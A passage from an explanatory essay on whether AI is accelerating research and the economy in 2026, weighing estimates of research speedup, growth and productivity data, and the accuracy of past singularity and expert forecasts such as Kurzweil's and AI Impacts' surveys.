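AI's share of the code is a much worse guide to the speed of research. Anthropic reported that each contributor added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view that some colleagues dispute, estimated what this might mean for research. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps only with coding, then under a standard economic formula their output is multiplied by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. Research also needs computers for experiments. If labor counts for 55 percent and computing for 45 percent, overall progress is multiplied by 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8.

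AI may also use more lines of code to do the same job. In an earlier METR experiment, programmers who could use AI wrote very roughly 1.8 times as much code per task.

| | All code equally useful | AI code 1.83 times as long |
|---|---|---|
| Code per person | 8 times | 4.4 times |
| Researchers' output | 2.8 times | 2.1 times |
| Overall progress | 1.8 times | 1.5 times |

Some of the new code is barely useful, such as an elaborate chart that nobody would have bothered to make by hand. Accounting for this would lower the figures further, while including help with reading, planning and writing would raise them.

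People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower. Those tools are now old, and METR (2026) explained in February that newer trials probably understate the benefit, because the programmers and tasks that gain most from AI tend to drop out of a study that sometimes forbids it. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, participants estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times in March 2027. They thought AI had tripled their speed, which again shows that gains in speed can far exceed gains in value.

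Ajeya Cotra, who also works at METR but did not take part in its assessment, reasoned in the opposite direction. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) infers from faster progress how much faster researchers must be working. Models improve through both better methods and more computing power, so if computing power grows no faster than before, methods must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace of progress. If experiments matter as much as labor, researchers must work four to nine times as fast. The easy discoveries also run out sooner, so by now the figure may be about ten.

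Others disagree about how researchers' productivity converts into overall progress. Kwa's formula requires researchers to work about 3.5 times as fast for overall progress to double. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses about five times, and quotes Anthropic as saying that the gain would have to be roughly ten times larger than the one it then observed. This range is too wide to work out the pace of progress from how productive researchers feel.

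Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A single doubling of the pace could be the start of an intelligence explosion or just the effect of a useful new tool. With a useful tool, the pace would then stay at about twice the old one or fall back as ideas get harder to find, whereas in an explosion it would double again in less time. A second assessment in late 2027, with the same methods and less of the evidence removed, could show much more clearly than the first which of the two is happening.

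### Growth, pay and electricity

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the government's revised estimate (Axios, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, 2026). That is fast for a rich country, but quarterly growth varies a lot, and part of this growth came from building the AI industry. Building a data center adds to output whether or not its computers later prove useful.

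Productivity is a better test of whether AI is making work more efficient. Output per hour in US nonfarm businesses rose 2.1 percent from a year earlier, according to *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). That increase was at the low end of the range for the past two years and close to the average since the Second World War. At that rate, output per hour takes 33 years to double.

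Investment and electricity use are rising much faster. Data centers used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge* (2026). The International Energy Agency projects that they will use 1,000 in 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026), which implies growth of about 16 percent a year. By contrast, Bogaart and colleagues report that the amount of new AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The two trends cannot both last until 2030 unless chips become far more efficient.

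Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the leading AI companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and combined revenue can accelerate even if each company grows at a constant rate, because the faster-growing company makes up more of the total each year. For example, if one company starts with $10 billion and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another starts with $1 billion and grows tenfold every year, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second, 6.4-fold in the third and 8-fold in the fourth.

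### Nordhaus's tests

The economist William Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, asked what the economy would look like on the way to explosive growth. His answer depends on how easily computing can replace other things. If the price of computing halves and people buy three times as much, they spend 50 percent more on it. The fastest-improving part of the economy then makes up a larger share of spending and raises overall growth. If they buy only 1.5 times as much, they spend 25 percent less, and slow sectors such as haircuts and nursing increasingly determine overall growth. Similarly, in production, if machines can easily replace workers, the machines' owners receive an ever larger share of income, and growth accelerates.

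Nordhaus derived seven tests from this reasoning and found that two supported an approaching singularity and five did not. Even if the two favorable trends continued, the singularity would not arrive until around the end of the century or later. His data ended before today's AI systems existed. The table compares five of the signs he looked for with recent evidence.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's finding | Late 2026 |
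|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | No | No, at 2.1 percent in the United States |
| Capital receives a growing share of income | Yes | Yes, judging by employees' falling share |
| Computers and software make up more of all capital | Yes | Probably, given the growth in AI computing |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | No | Unclear, though investment in data centers is surging |
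| Spending shifts toward products that get cheaper fastest | No | Unclear; AI revenue is soaring from a small base |

The second row has changed most. American employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of national income in the third quarter, and 2026 may become the first year below half since records began in 1929, according to *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, 2026). Nordhaus's model predicts a falling share, but higher profits for other reasons would have the same effect. The productivity test is less likely to be met for unrelated reasons, and the economy still does not meet it.

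However, productivity figures would be slow to reveal a transformation. Suppose that AI accounts for 1 percent of the economy and that this part doubles every year while the rest grows by 2 percent. Total growth is about 3 percent in the first year, 4 in the second, 6 in the third, 9 in the fourth and 15 in the fifth. The first two years would be indistinguishable from an ordinary boom. Today's figures therefore show that AI has not yet transformed the economy, but they are weak evidence about whether it will in the 2030s.

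### Why invention can outrun adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades even if the technology improves quickly. They distinguish inventing a method, turning it into products, and getting people and organizations to use those products well, and they argue that each step can only happen so fast. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came when they rearranged their factories around many small motors and retrained their workers, which took about 40 years. In medicine and other fields where mistakes are dangerous, people also have good reasons to wait for evidence that a system is reliable.

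One reply is that AI, unlike electricity, might help to reorganize the businesses that adopt it. An AI system able to do a whole office job could read the company's documents, ask questions and start work, much as a new employee does, so the company would not have to redesign itself first. If the company refused to adopt AI, a rival staffed mainly by AI could take its customers. Such systems could spread as fast as computers to run them became available.

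The reply depends on AI that can do whole jobs, which the best systems apparently cannot do yet. Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* how Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work. None met its standard for employees, not even the two that scored highest on its index. One organization's tasks are a small sample, but the results support Narayanan and Kapoor's point that test scores can outpace usefulness.

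Anthropic is a rough test of both arguments. Its staff know the technology, want to use it and need nobody's permission, so adoption there should be about as fast as it can be anywhere. The amount of code rose eightfold within a few years, far faster than electric motors spread. But progress only about doubled, because writing code was only part of the work. Other limits would therefore keep results behind ability even if slow institutions were removed.

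### "Past the event horizon"

Klainerman quotes two technology leaders who have announced the singularity. Both run companies that benefit when investors believe this. In February 2025 Elon Musk said that "we are on the event horizon of the singularity". That June Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started."

Klainerman takes the metaphor to mean that AI can now improve itself without people, but Altman claimed less than that. In the same essay, *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he described scientists using AI to speed up AI research and called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". In 2026, METR's findings support that modest claim better than any evidence that was public when he made it.

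Whether the singularity has begun depends on the definition. One of the meanings Sandberg collected covers any technology that helps to improve technology. By that definition, it began long before Altman's essay, because engineers have used computers to design computers for decades. Vinge's version requires intelligence greater than ours. AI now exceeds people at some kinds of mathematics, but Epoch AI's trial suggests that it still falls short of a good employee at ordinary office work. Good's intelligence explosion requires machines to design their successors, but people still direct the research at Anthropic. Von Neumann described a point after which human affairs could not continue as before, and productivity growth at its postwar average is hard to reconcile with having passed that point.

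AI progress has also stayed fairly predictable so far, whereas the event horizon school expects a singularity to be unpredictable. A straight line fitted to the records up to June came within six points of the November record.

### From better AI to implants and factories

If AI research keeps accelerating, other technologies will not automatically keep pace. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares a tenfold acceleration of technology to a world in which people are awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Inventions would arrive ten times as fast, but people would have no more time to test them, debate them and write rules for them. During the COVID-19 pandemic, American regulators held a key meeting on a vaccine almost a month after its maker announced the trial results, possibly because the rules require at least 15 days' public notice.

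This problem is severe for brain implants. Suppose a new implant takes two years to design and eight years to test in patients. If AI makes the design work 100 times faster, the whole process still takes just over eight years. AI can improve the software of implants that people already have, as it did for the Davis participant, but it cannot quickly show that an electrode will last for decades. Researchers also cannot learn from a proof about prime numbers which signals would give a healthy brain a new ability.

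The link to self-copying factories is closer, because better AI could supply the skilled robot control that estimates of an industrial explosion assume. It would not by itself supply the motors, bearings and chips. Each additional robot needs as much metal as the first, unlike the Riemann proof, whose 17 million lines anyone can copy in minutes. The AI industry has the best AI and enormous sums to spend, but according to the International Energy Agency, shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment, and delays in connecting to the grid, now limit how fast it can build data centers.

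## Past forecasts and present expert opinion

The evidence from 2026 fits both a brief acceleration and the start of an intelligence explosion, so many people rely on expert opinion instead. Singularity writers have been predicting dates for more than a century, and AI researchers have answered surveys about the future of their field since at least 2009. Enough of those dates have passed to check how accurate such forecasts tend to be.

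### Dates that have come and gone

| Forecaster | Forecast | Date | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henry Adams, 1909 | Progress becomes infinitely fast | 2025 at the latest | Wrong |
| I. J. Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not | By 2000 | Wrong |
| Vernor Vinge, 1993 | Intelligence greater than ours | Between 2005 and 2030 | Four years left |
| Ray Kurzweil, 1999 | AI that matches people | 2029 | Three years left |
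| Ray Kurzweil, 2005 | The singularity | 2045 | 19 years left |

Adams had the weakest method, because coal production is poor evidence about how fast people will think. According to Fisher and Severini, he applied his coal-mining trend even to human thought, which he believed advanced as regularly as a law of motion.

Good was more careful, writing only that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built within the twentieth century. Even when a forecaster is right to give events a 55 percent chance, about 45 percent of them will not happen, so this one miss is weak evidence against Good's judgment.

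Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Suppose he meant a 10 percent chance that it would fall outside that range, split evenly between too early and too late, with the other 90 percent spread evenly over the 26 years from 2005 through 2030. That implies a 19 percent chance of no superhuman intelligence by the end of 2026. A skeptic certain of that outcome gave it 100 percent, so events since then favor the skeptic by about five to one.

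On the same assumptions, someone who still trusts Vinge's forecast should now give a 73 percent chance that superhuman intelligence will arrive in the next four years. The figure comes entirely from the deadline, because anyone confident of a deadline has to expect the event more strongly as the deadline approaches, even if nothing else has changed.

### How accurate was Kurzweil?

Kurzweil's record is the easiest to check because he published many dated predictions. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) graded 147 of the book's predictions for 2009. He counted 115 as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong.

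Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who has studied AI forecasts, organized an independent check of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, described in *Assessing Kurzweil*. He divided the predictions into 172 statements and had nine volunteers rate them on a five-point scale from true to false, with a middle option for statements they could not decide. A second group, recruited through a volunteering website, gave harsher ratings.

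Armstrong later repeated the exercise for 2019 with 105 statements. Of the 34 volunteers, 24 rated every statement. Under the rules in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, they were to judge only accuracy, so a trivial prediction such as "people will breathe oxygen" would count as true. They also had to ignore the effects of COVID-19, which began to change daily life a few months after the period being assessed.

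| Predictions for | Who scored them | Statements | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Kurzweil | 147 | 86% | 2%, plus 12% partly correct |
| 2009 | Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| 2009 | Second group of volunteers | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| 2019 | 34 volunteers | 105 | About 24% | About 65% |

Kurzweil's main defense is that his dates referred to decades, so a prediction that came true a few years late was essentially correct. This explains little of the disagreement, because without the 12 predictions he excused this way, the score he gave himself falls only from 86 to 78 percent, still far above the volunteers' 42 percent.

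Much of the rest depends on how the predictions are interpreted. Kurzweil predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewelry. He marked this correct because people carried phones in their pockets and wore music players on their sleeves. He also defended a prediction about displays that project images directly onto the eye, since some military units had them and he had never claimed they would be common. In both cases, a reader in 1999 would probably have imagined something more impressive.

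The score also depends on how a grader divides the text. One sentence predicted that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, so a forecaster can raise his score by adding safe predictions to a bold one.

Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very poor at assessing himself. He thought even 30 percent was much better than chance, because most of the statements were fairly specific. But nobody knows how well other informed people would have done with the same questions in 1999. Kurzweil also had a reason to rate himself generously. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* points out that his ventures depended on the credibility of his vision, including a "university" that charged $15,000 for a nine-day course.

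### Computers, headsets and bodies

Kurzweil did best on software. In the 1980s, he predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and one did in 1997. He was also right that neural networks would be in wide use by 2019, and that people would use speech recognition and translation software in everyday life. One reader of Armstrong's results noticed that several of these predictions had come true only in the last few years, and that extrapolating from the methods of 1999 would not have suggested them.

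His predictions about hardware were worse. He expected chips made from three-dimensional lattices of carbon nanotubes to be common by 2019, but manufacturers still used silicon. The volunteers who assessed his predictions for 2019 unanimously rejected five statements, including ones about phone calls with three-dimensional images and a fully convincing artificial sense of touch.

Kurzweil's medical forecasts have been even less accurate. He wrote in 2001 that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year every year. It was actually rising by about 0.3 years annually worldwide and 0.2 in the United States, and the gains did not accelerate as he expected. He also imagined computers embedded in people's bodies by 2019. Pacemakers arguably qualify, but Neuralink's first patient did not receive an implant until 2024.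 The microscopic brain robots he predicted are not due until the 2030s.

Richard Albright found a similar pattern in a list of 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published in 1967 as very likely by the end of the century. Their forecasts about computing and communication came true much more often than those in other fields. Forecasters could extend a long, steady trend in computing, and a new program can reach millions of people as soon as it works, without the years of trials that a new implant or drug has to go through.

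Kurzweil thinks this difference is disappearing. He applies his law of accelerating returns only to information technologies, and in 2010 he said that medicine had just become one, because researchers could now read genes and design treatments on computers. By his account, the amount of genetic data had doubled every year since 1990. More genetic data does not necessarily lead to longer lives, but his dates for ending aging assume that it soon will.

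### Why a forecast needs a deadline

If someone makes 100 undated predictions, each with a 3 percent chance of coming true in any given year, about 26 will have come true after ten years, 46 after twenty and 78 after fifty. The forecaster will seem more accurate over time without having learned anything. Like Bostrom's long-run argument, such predictions can't be proved wrong, however long we wait.

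To measure how well forecasters judge uncertainty, others need probabilities as well as dates, so that they can check whether events given a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time. In 2019 Muehlhauser reviewed studies of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and concluded that one can learn little from these studies about how accurate such forecasts can be. Most forecasters had used vague words or given no probabilities.

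Some of Kurzweil's defenders accept that his dates were too early but think he got the order of events right. One reader of the 2019 results proposed two possible corrections. If Kurzweil's dates are about ten years too early, most of his predictions for 2019 should be true by 2029, and if everything takes twice as long as he thought, they should be true by 2039. The table applies both corrections to his best-known dates.

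| Prediction | Original date | Ten years late | Twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that matches people (made in 1999) | 2029 | 2039 | 2059 |
| The singularity (made in 2005) | 2045 | 2055 | 2085 |

He has been more accurate about software than about hardware or medicine, so his date for AI may need a smaller correction than his dates for robots in the brain.

### What AI researchers expected in 2023

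A single forecaster may be unusually optimistic, so surveys combine the views of many people. In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts invited people who had published at six leading AI venues to predict the future of their field. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that 2,778 people responded, or 15 percent of those invited.

AI Impacts told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. It asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others, chosen at random, when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. It also gave half of the respondents probabilities and asked for years, and gave the other half years and asked for probabilities.

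| Question | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| Every task, given probabilities | 2040 |
| Every task, given years | 2057 |
| Every task, both forms combined | 2047 |
| Every occupation, both forms combined | 2116 |

Because jobs consist of tasks, machines that can do every task should also be able to do every job. Yet respondents expected machines to be able to do every job 69 years after they could do every task. Other differences between the two questions may have affected the answers. For example, before forecasting when machines could do every job, people who received that question had to think about specific workers, such as surgeons and truck drivers, and name a job that machines would take over last. That may have reminded them how hard some jobs are.

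AI Impacts also asked respondents about the argument that once AI does nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times as fast within five years. The median answer was that this was about as likely as not. The survey's other two questions on escalation concerned what would happen after machines could do every task.

| Development | Chance within 2 years | Chance within 30 years |
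|---|---|---|
| Technological progress worldwide becomes dramatically faster | 20% | 80% |
| AI becomes vastly better than people at every profession | 10% | 60% |

The typical respondent therefore thought that human-level AI would probably lead to radical change, but not within two years. This is closer to Kurzweil's gradual singularity than to Vinge's sudden one. Grace and colleagues found almost the same answers in 2016 and 2022, even though the expected date of human-level AI changed considerably.

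The survey covered robots but not brain implants. Respondents gave at least even odds that a robot could fold laundry within ten years, but expected wiring a house to take longer. They also expected AI to write a bestselling novel about twenty years before it could prove publishable theorems.

### Who answers a survey

A low response rate can bias a survey even if many people take part. If 15 percent of those invited respond, and 60 percent of them hold some view, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 9 to 94 percent, depending on what the others think. AI Impacts' *FAQ* compares the 2023 survey with a rival survey that had 53 percent more respondents but a response rate of only 4 percent. At that rate, if 60 percent of respondents held the view, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 2 to 98 percent.

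Such extremes are unlikely. AI Impacts paid people to respond and revealed little about the topic in its invitations, so that people with strong opinions would not be much more likely to answer. Its checks found no large bias. Only 7.6 percent of respondents had thought extensively about when AI would surpass people, which suggests that enthusiasts did not dominate the survey, but also means that most respondents had not studied the question.

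Forecasts can differ greatly between groups. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a later survey whose respondents were roughly junior AI professionals with views common among people who work on AI safety. Half of them expected human-level AI by 2030, 17 years earlier than the researchers in the 2023 survey.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, runs a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In 2025 the institute reported that experts gave a 23 percent chance to very rapid AI progress by 2030. But it had asked the experts what share of the panel would later say that such a scenario best described the world. An expert could be certain that most of the panel will reject the rapid scenario and still expect 23 percent to choose it. According to *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute corrected its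 report after readers pointed out the error.

Wording can hugely affect people's estimates of the chance of unlikely events. Grace and colleagues mention an earlier study in which the public's estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million between two ways of asking. AI researchers are probably less sensitive to wording, but the dates they gave for machines that can do everything still differed by most of a century between two versions of the question.

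### Recent forecasts of AI were too slow

Singularity writers have mostly predicted change too early, but experts who forecast the last two years of AI mostly expected slower progress than occurred. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the median respondent to the 2024 survey in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. AI solved two of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis, in late 2026.

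The institute's panel did better. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve or help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Todd had given a 7 percent chance of a solution by the end of 2027.

| What people predicted | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | Todd: 32% at the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
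| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion at the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the time a human expert needs | Panel's experts: 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |

Superforecasters are people who have been unusually accurate in forecasting tournaments, mostly about politics and world events. Todd found that they and the general public had underestimated AI most, while AI experts had done somewhat better. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Things they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

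Todd selected the forecasts and graded his own among them, so his overall ranking is less reliable than the individual results. Epoch AI found that the median forecast for tests related to AI research in 2025 was mostly accurate. As Todd notes, most forecasters also correctly expected no large effect on output or employment by now. Experts were better at predicting AI's effects than its abilities, so they do not always underestimate it.

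### Expert opinion in 2026

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale that compares it with earlier technologies. The institute published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

| AI in 2040 is as important as | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity ("technology of the century") | 35% | 34% |
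| Agriculture ("technology of the millennium") | 24% | 23% |
| The rise of humans ("technology of the epoch") | 11% | 8.5% |

The last row is the change to which Vinge compared the singularity. The experts gave a change of that size about one chance in nine within 14 years, which is high for an event that has happened only once. They gave a 35 percent chance to a change at least as large as agriculture. Both groups had become more likely to expect large effects since the summer of 2025, and the superforecasters' views had shifted more.

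The panel also predicted when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of their tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The typical expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median forecast date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance of 2039 or earlier and a 25 percent chance of later than 2065.

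The even odds of AGI by 2050 apply only to the 80 percent of cases in which AGI arrives before 2100. Across all cases, the chance is about 40 percent by 2050 and reaches 50 percent in the late 2050s. The definition of AGI also leaves out physical work, so the experts could expect AGI without expecting robots that build factories.

Another of the Forecasting Research Institute's surveys, reported in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), did include robots. From October 2025 to February 2026, 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public predicted the state of AI and the American economy. The economists gave a 14 percent chance that a "rapid" scenario would best describe the world in 2030. In that scenario, AI can run a business as well as a competent chief executive, and robots do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people.

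Even in that scenario, the median economist expected growth of only 3.5 percent a year in 2050, compared with 2.5 percent in their ordinary forecast. The economists put an 80 percent chance on growth between 1 and 7 percent. Growth of 7 percent would double the economy every ten years, which would be extraordinary for a rich country, but it is well below the 20 percent or more that many models predict once machines can do every task.

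Part of the gap may come from bottlenecks in the few tasks the scenario leaves to people. The economists also pointed to slow adoption, aging populations, and shortages of energy and chips. Others doubted that a developed country could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has. That is a reasonable objection to a date in the 2030s, but history is a weak guide to what would happen if machines could do every job, because no country has ever had such machines.

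In the working paper behind these results, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) find that experts disagree mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less about how soon it will arrive. To judge whether AI will cause an industrial explosion, economists therefore need to know how quickly firms could build and use robots, as well as what AI will be able to do.

### Forecasts for 2027

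Some forecasters now expect an intelligence explosion within months. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported in November that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. In 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research. Todd says events have since moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the scenario.

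In August 2026 the group's forecaster who was most optimistic about the speed of AI gave a 50 percent chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029. This is an AI so capable that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. By November all of the group's forecasters thought it would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain the change in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

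Their main new evidence was METR's assessment of Anthropic, which implied that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold and that the world was five months ahead of their scenario. At the low end of METR's range, progress would be 1.3 times its old pace and AI would be speeding it up only 1.24-fold, which is much weaker evidence for an explosion in 2027.

Lifland and colleagues study AI progress full time, unlike most of the researchers who answer surveys, and forecasts like theirs have recently been more accurate than forecasts of slower progress. Their forecast is also precise enough that events could prove it wrong within 13 months. But they moved a date by more than a year after a single uncertain measurement, and people who already expect an explosion may read ambiguous evidence as a sign of one. Their forecast is reason enough to prepare for an explosion, though not to be confident that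 one will happen.

### What missed dates imply about feasibility

A forecast can miss its date because the technology is impossible, takes longer than expected, or isn't something people want. Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 include examples of the last two. For example, he expected most teaching and meetings to take place remotely. This was already technically possible, but people preferred to meet in person until the pandemic made remote contact normal for a while in 2020.

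The forecast of nanotube chips was a different kind of mistake, since computers improved without them as manufacturers kept improving silicon. Bostrom's long-run argument concerns capabilities, so the failure of one route to them barely weakens it. Von Foerster's forecast failed for a more serious reason. Falling birth rates broke the feedback behind his curve, so the forecast would not have come true later either.

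Changes in a forecast date can also be informative. If a project is on schedule, the remaining wait should shrink by a year every year.

| Event and forecaster | Year of forecast | Expected date | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task (AI researchers) | 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| | 2022 | 2060 | 38 |
| | 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| Medicine adds a year of life per year (Kurzweil) | 2001 | 2011 | 10 |
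| | 2016 | 2029 | 13 |
| | 2026 | 2032 | 6 |

The expected wait for human-level AI shrank by 21 years in only seven years, mostly after systems like ChatGPT appeared, while Kurzweil's predicted wait for the end of aging shrank by four years in 25. His repeated delays suggest that he does not know how much work remains. They are much weaker evidence that the work can never be finished, because people can badly misjudge how long an achievable task will take.

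A missed forecast is stronger evidence against a technology when researchers have tried hard to develop it and made little progress. Good's predicted date passed when computers were far weaker than today's, so the miss revealed little about what later machines could do. A century of well-funded research on aging that failed to extend maximum lifespan would be much stronger evidence, though mainly against the methods tried.

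A poor record weakens arguments that rely on a forecaster's authority. Kurzweil's confidence is a small reason to believe a claim about software and almost no reason to believe one about medicine. The case that people can control aging has to rest on biology and trials of treatments.
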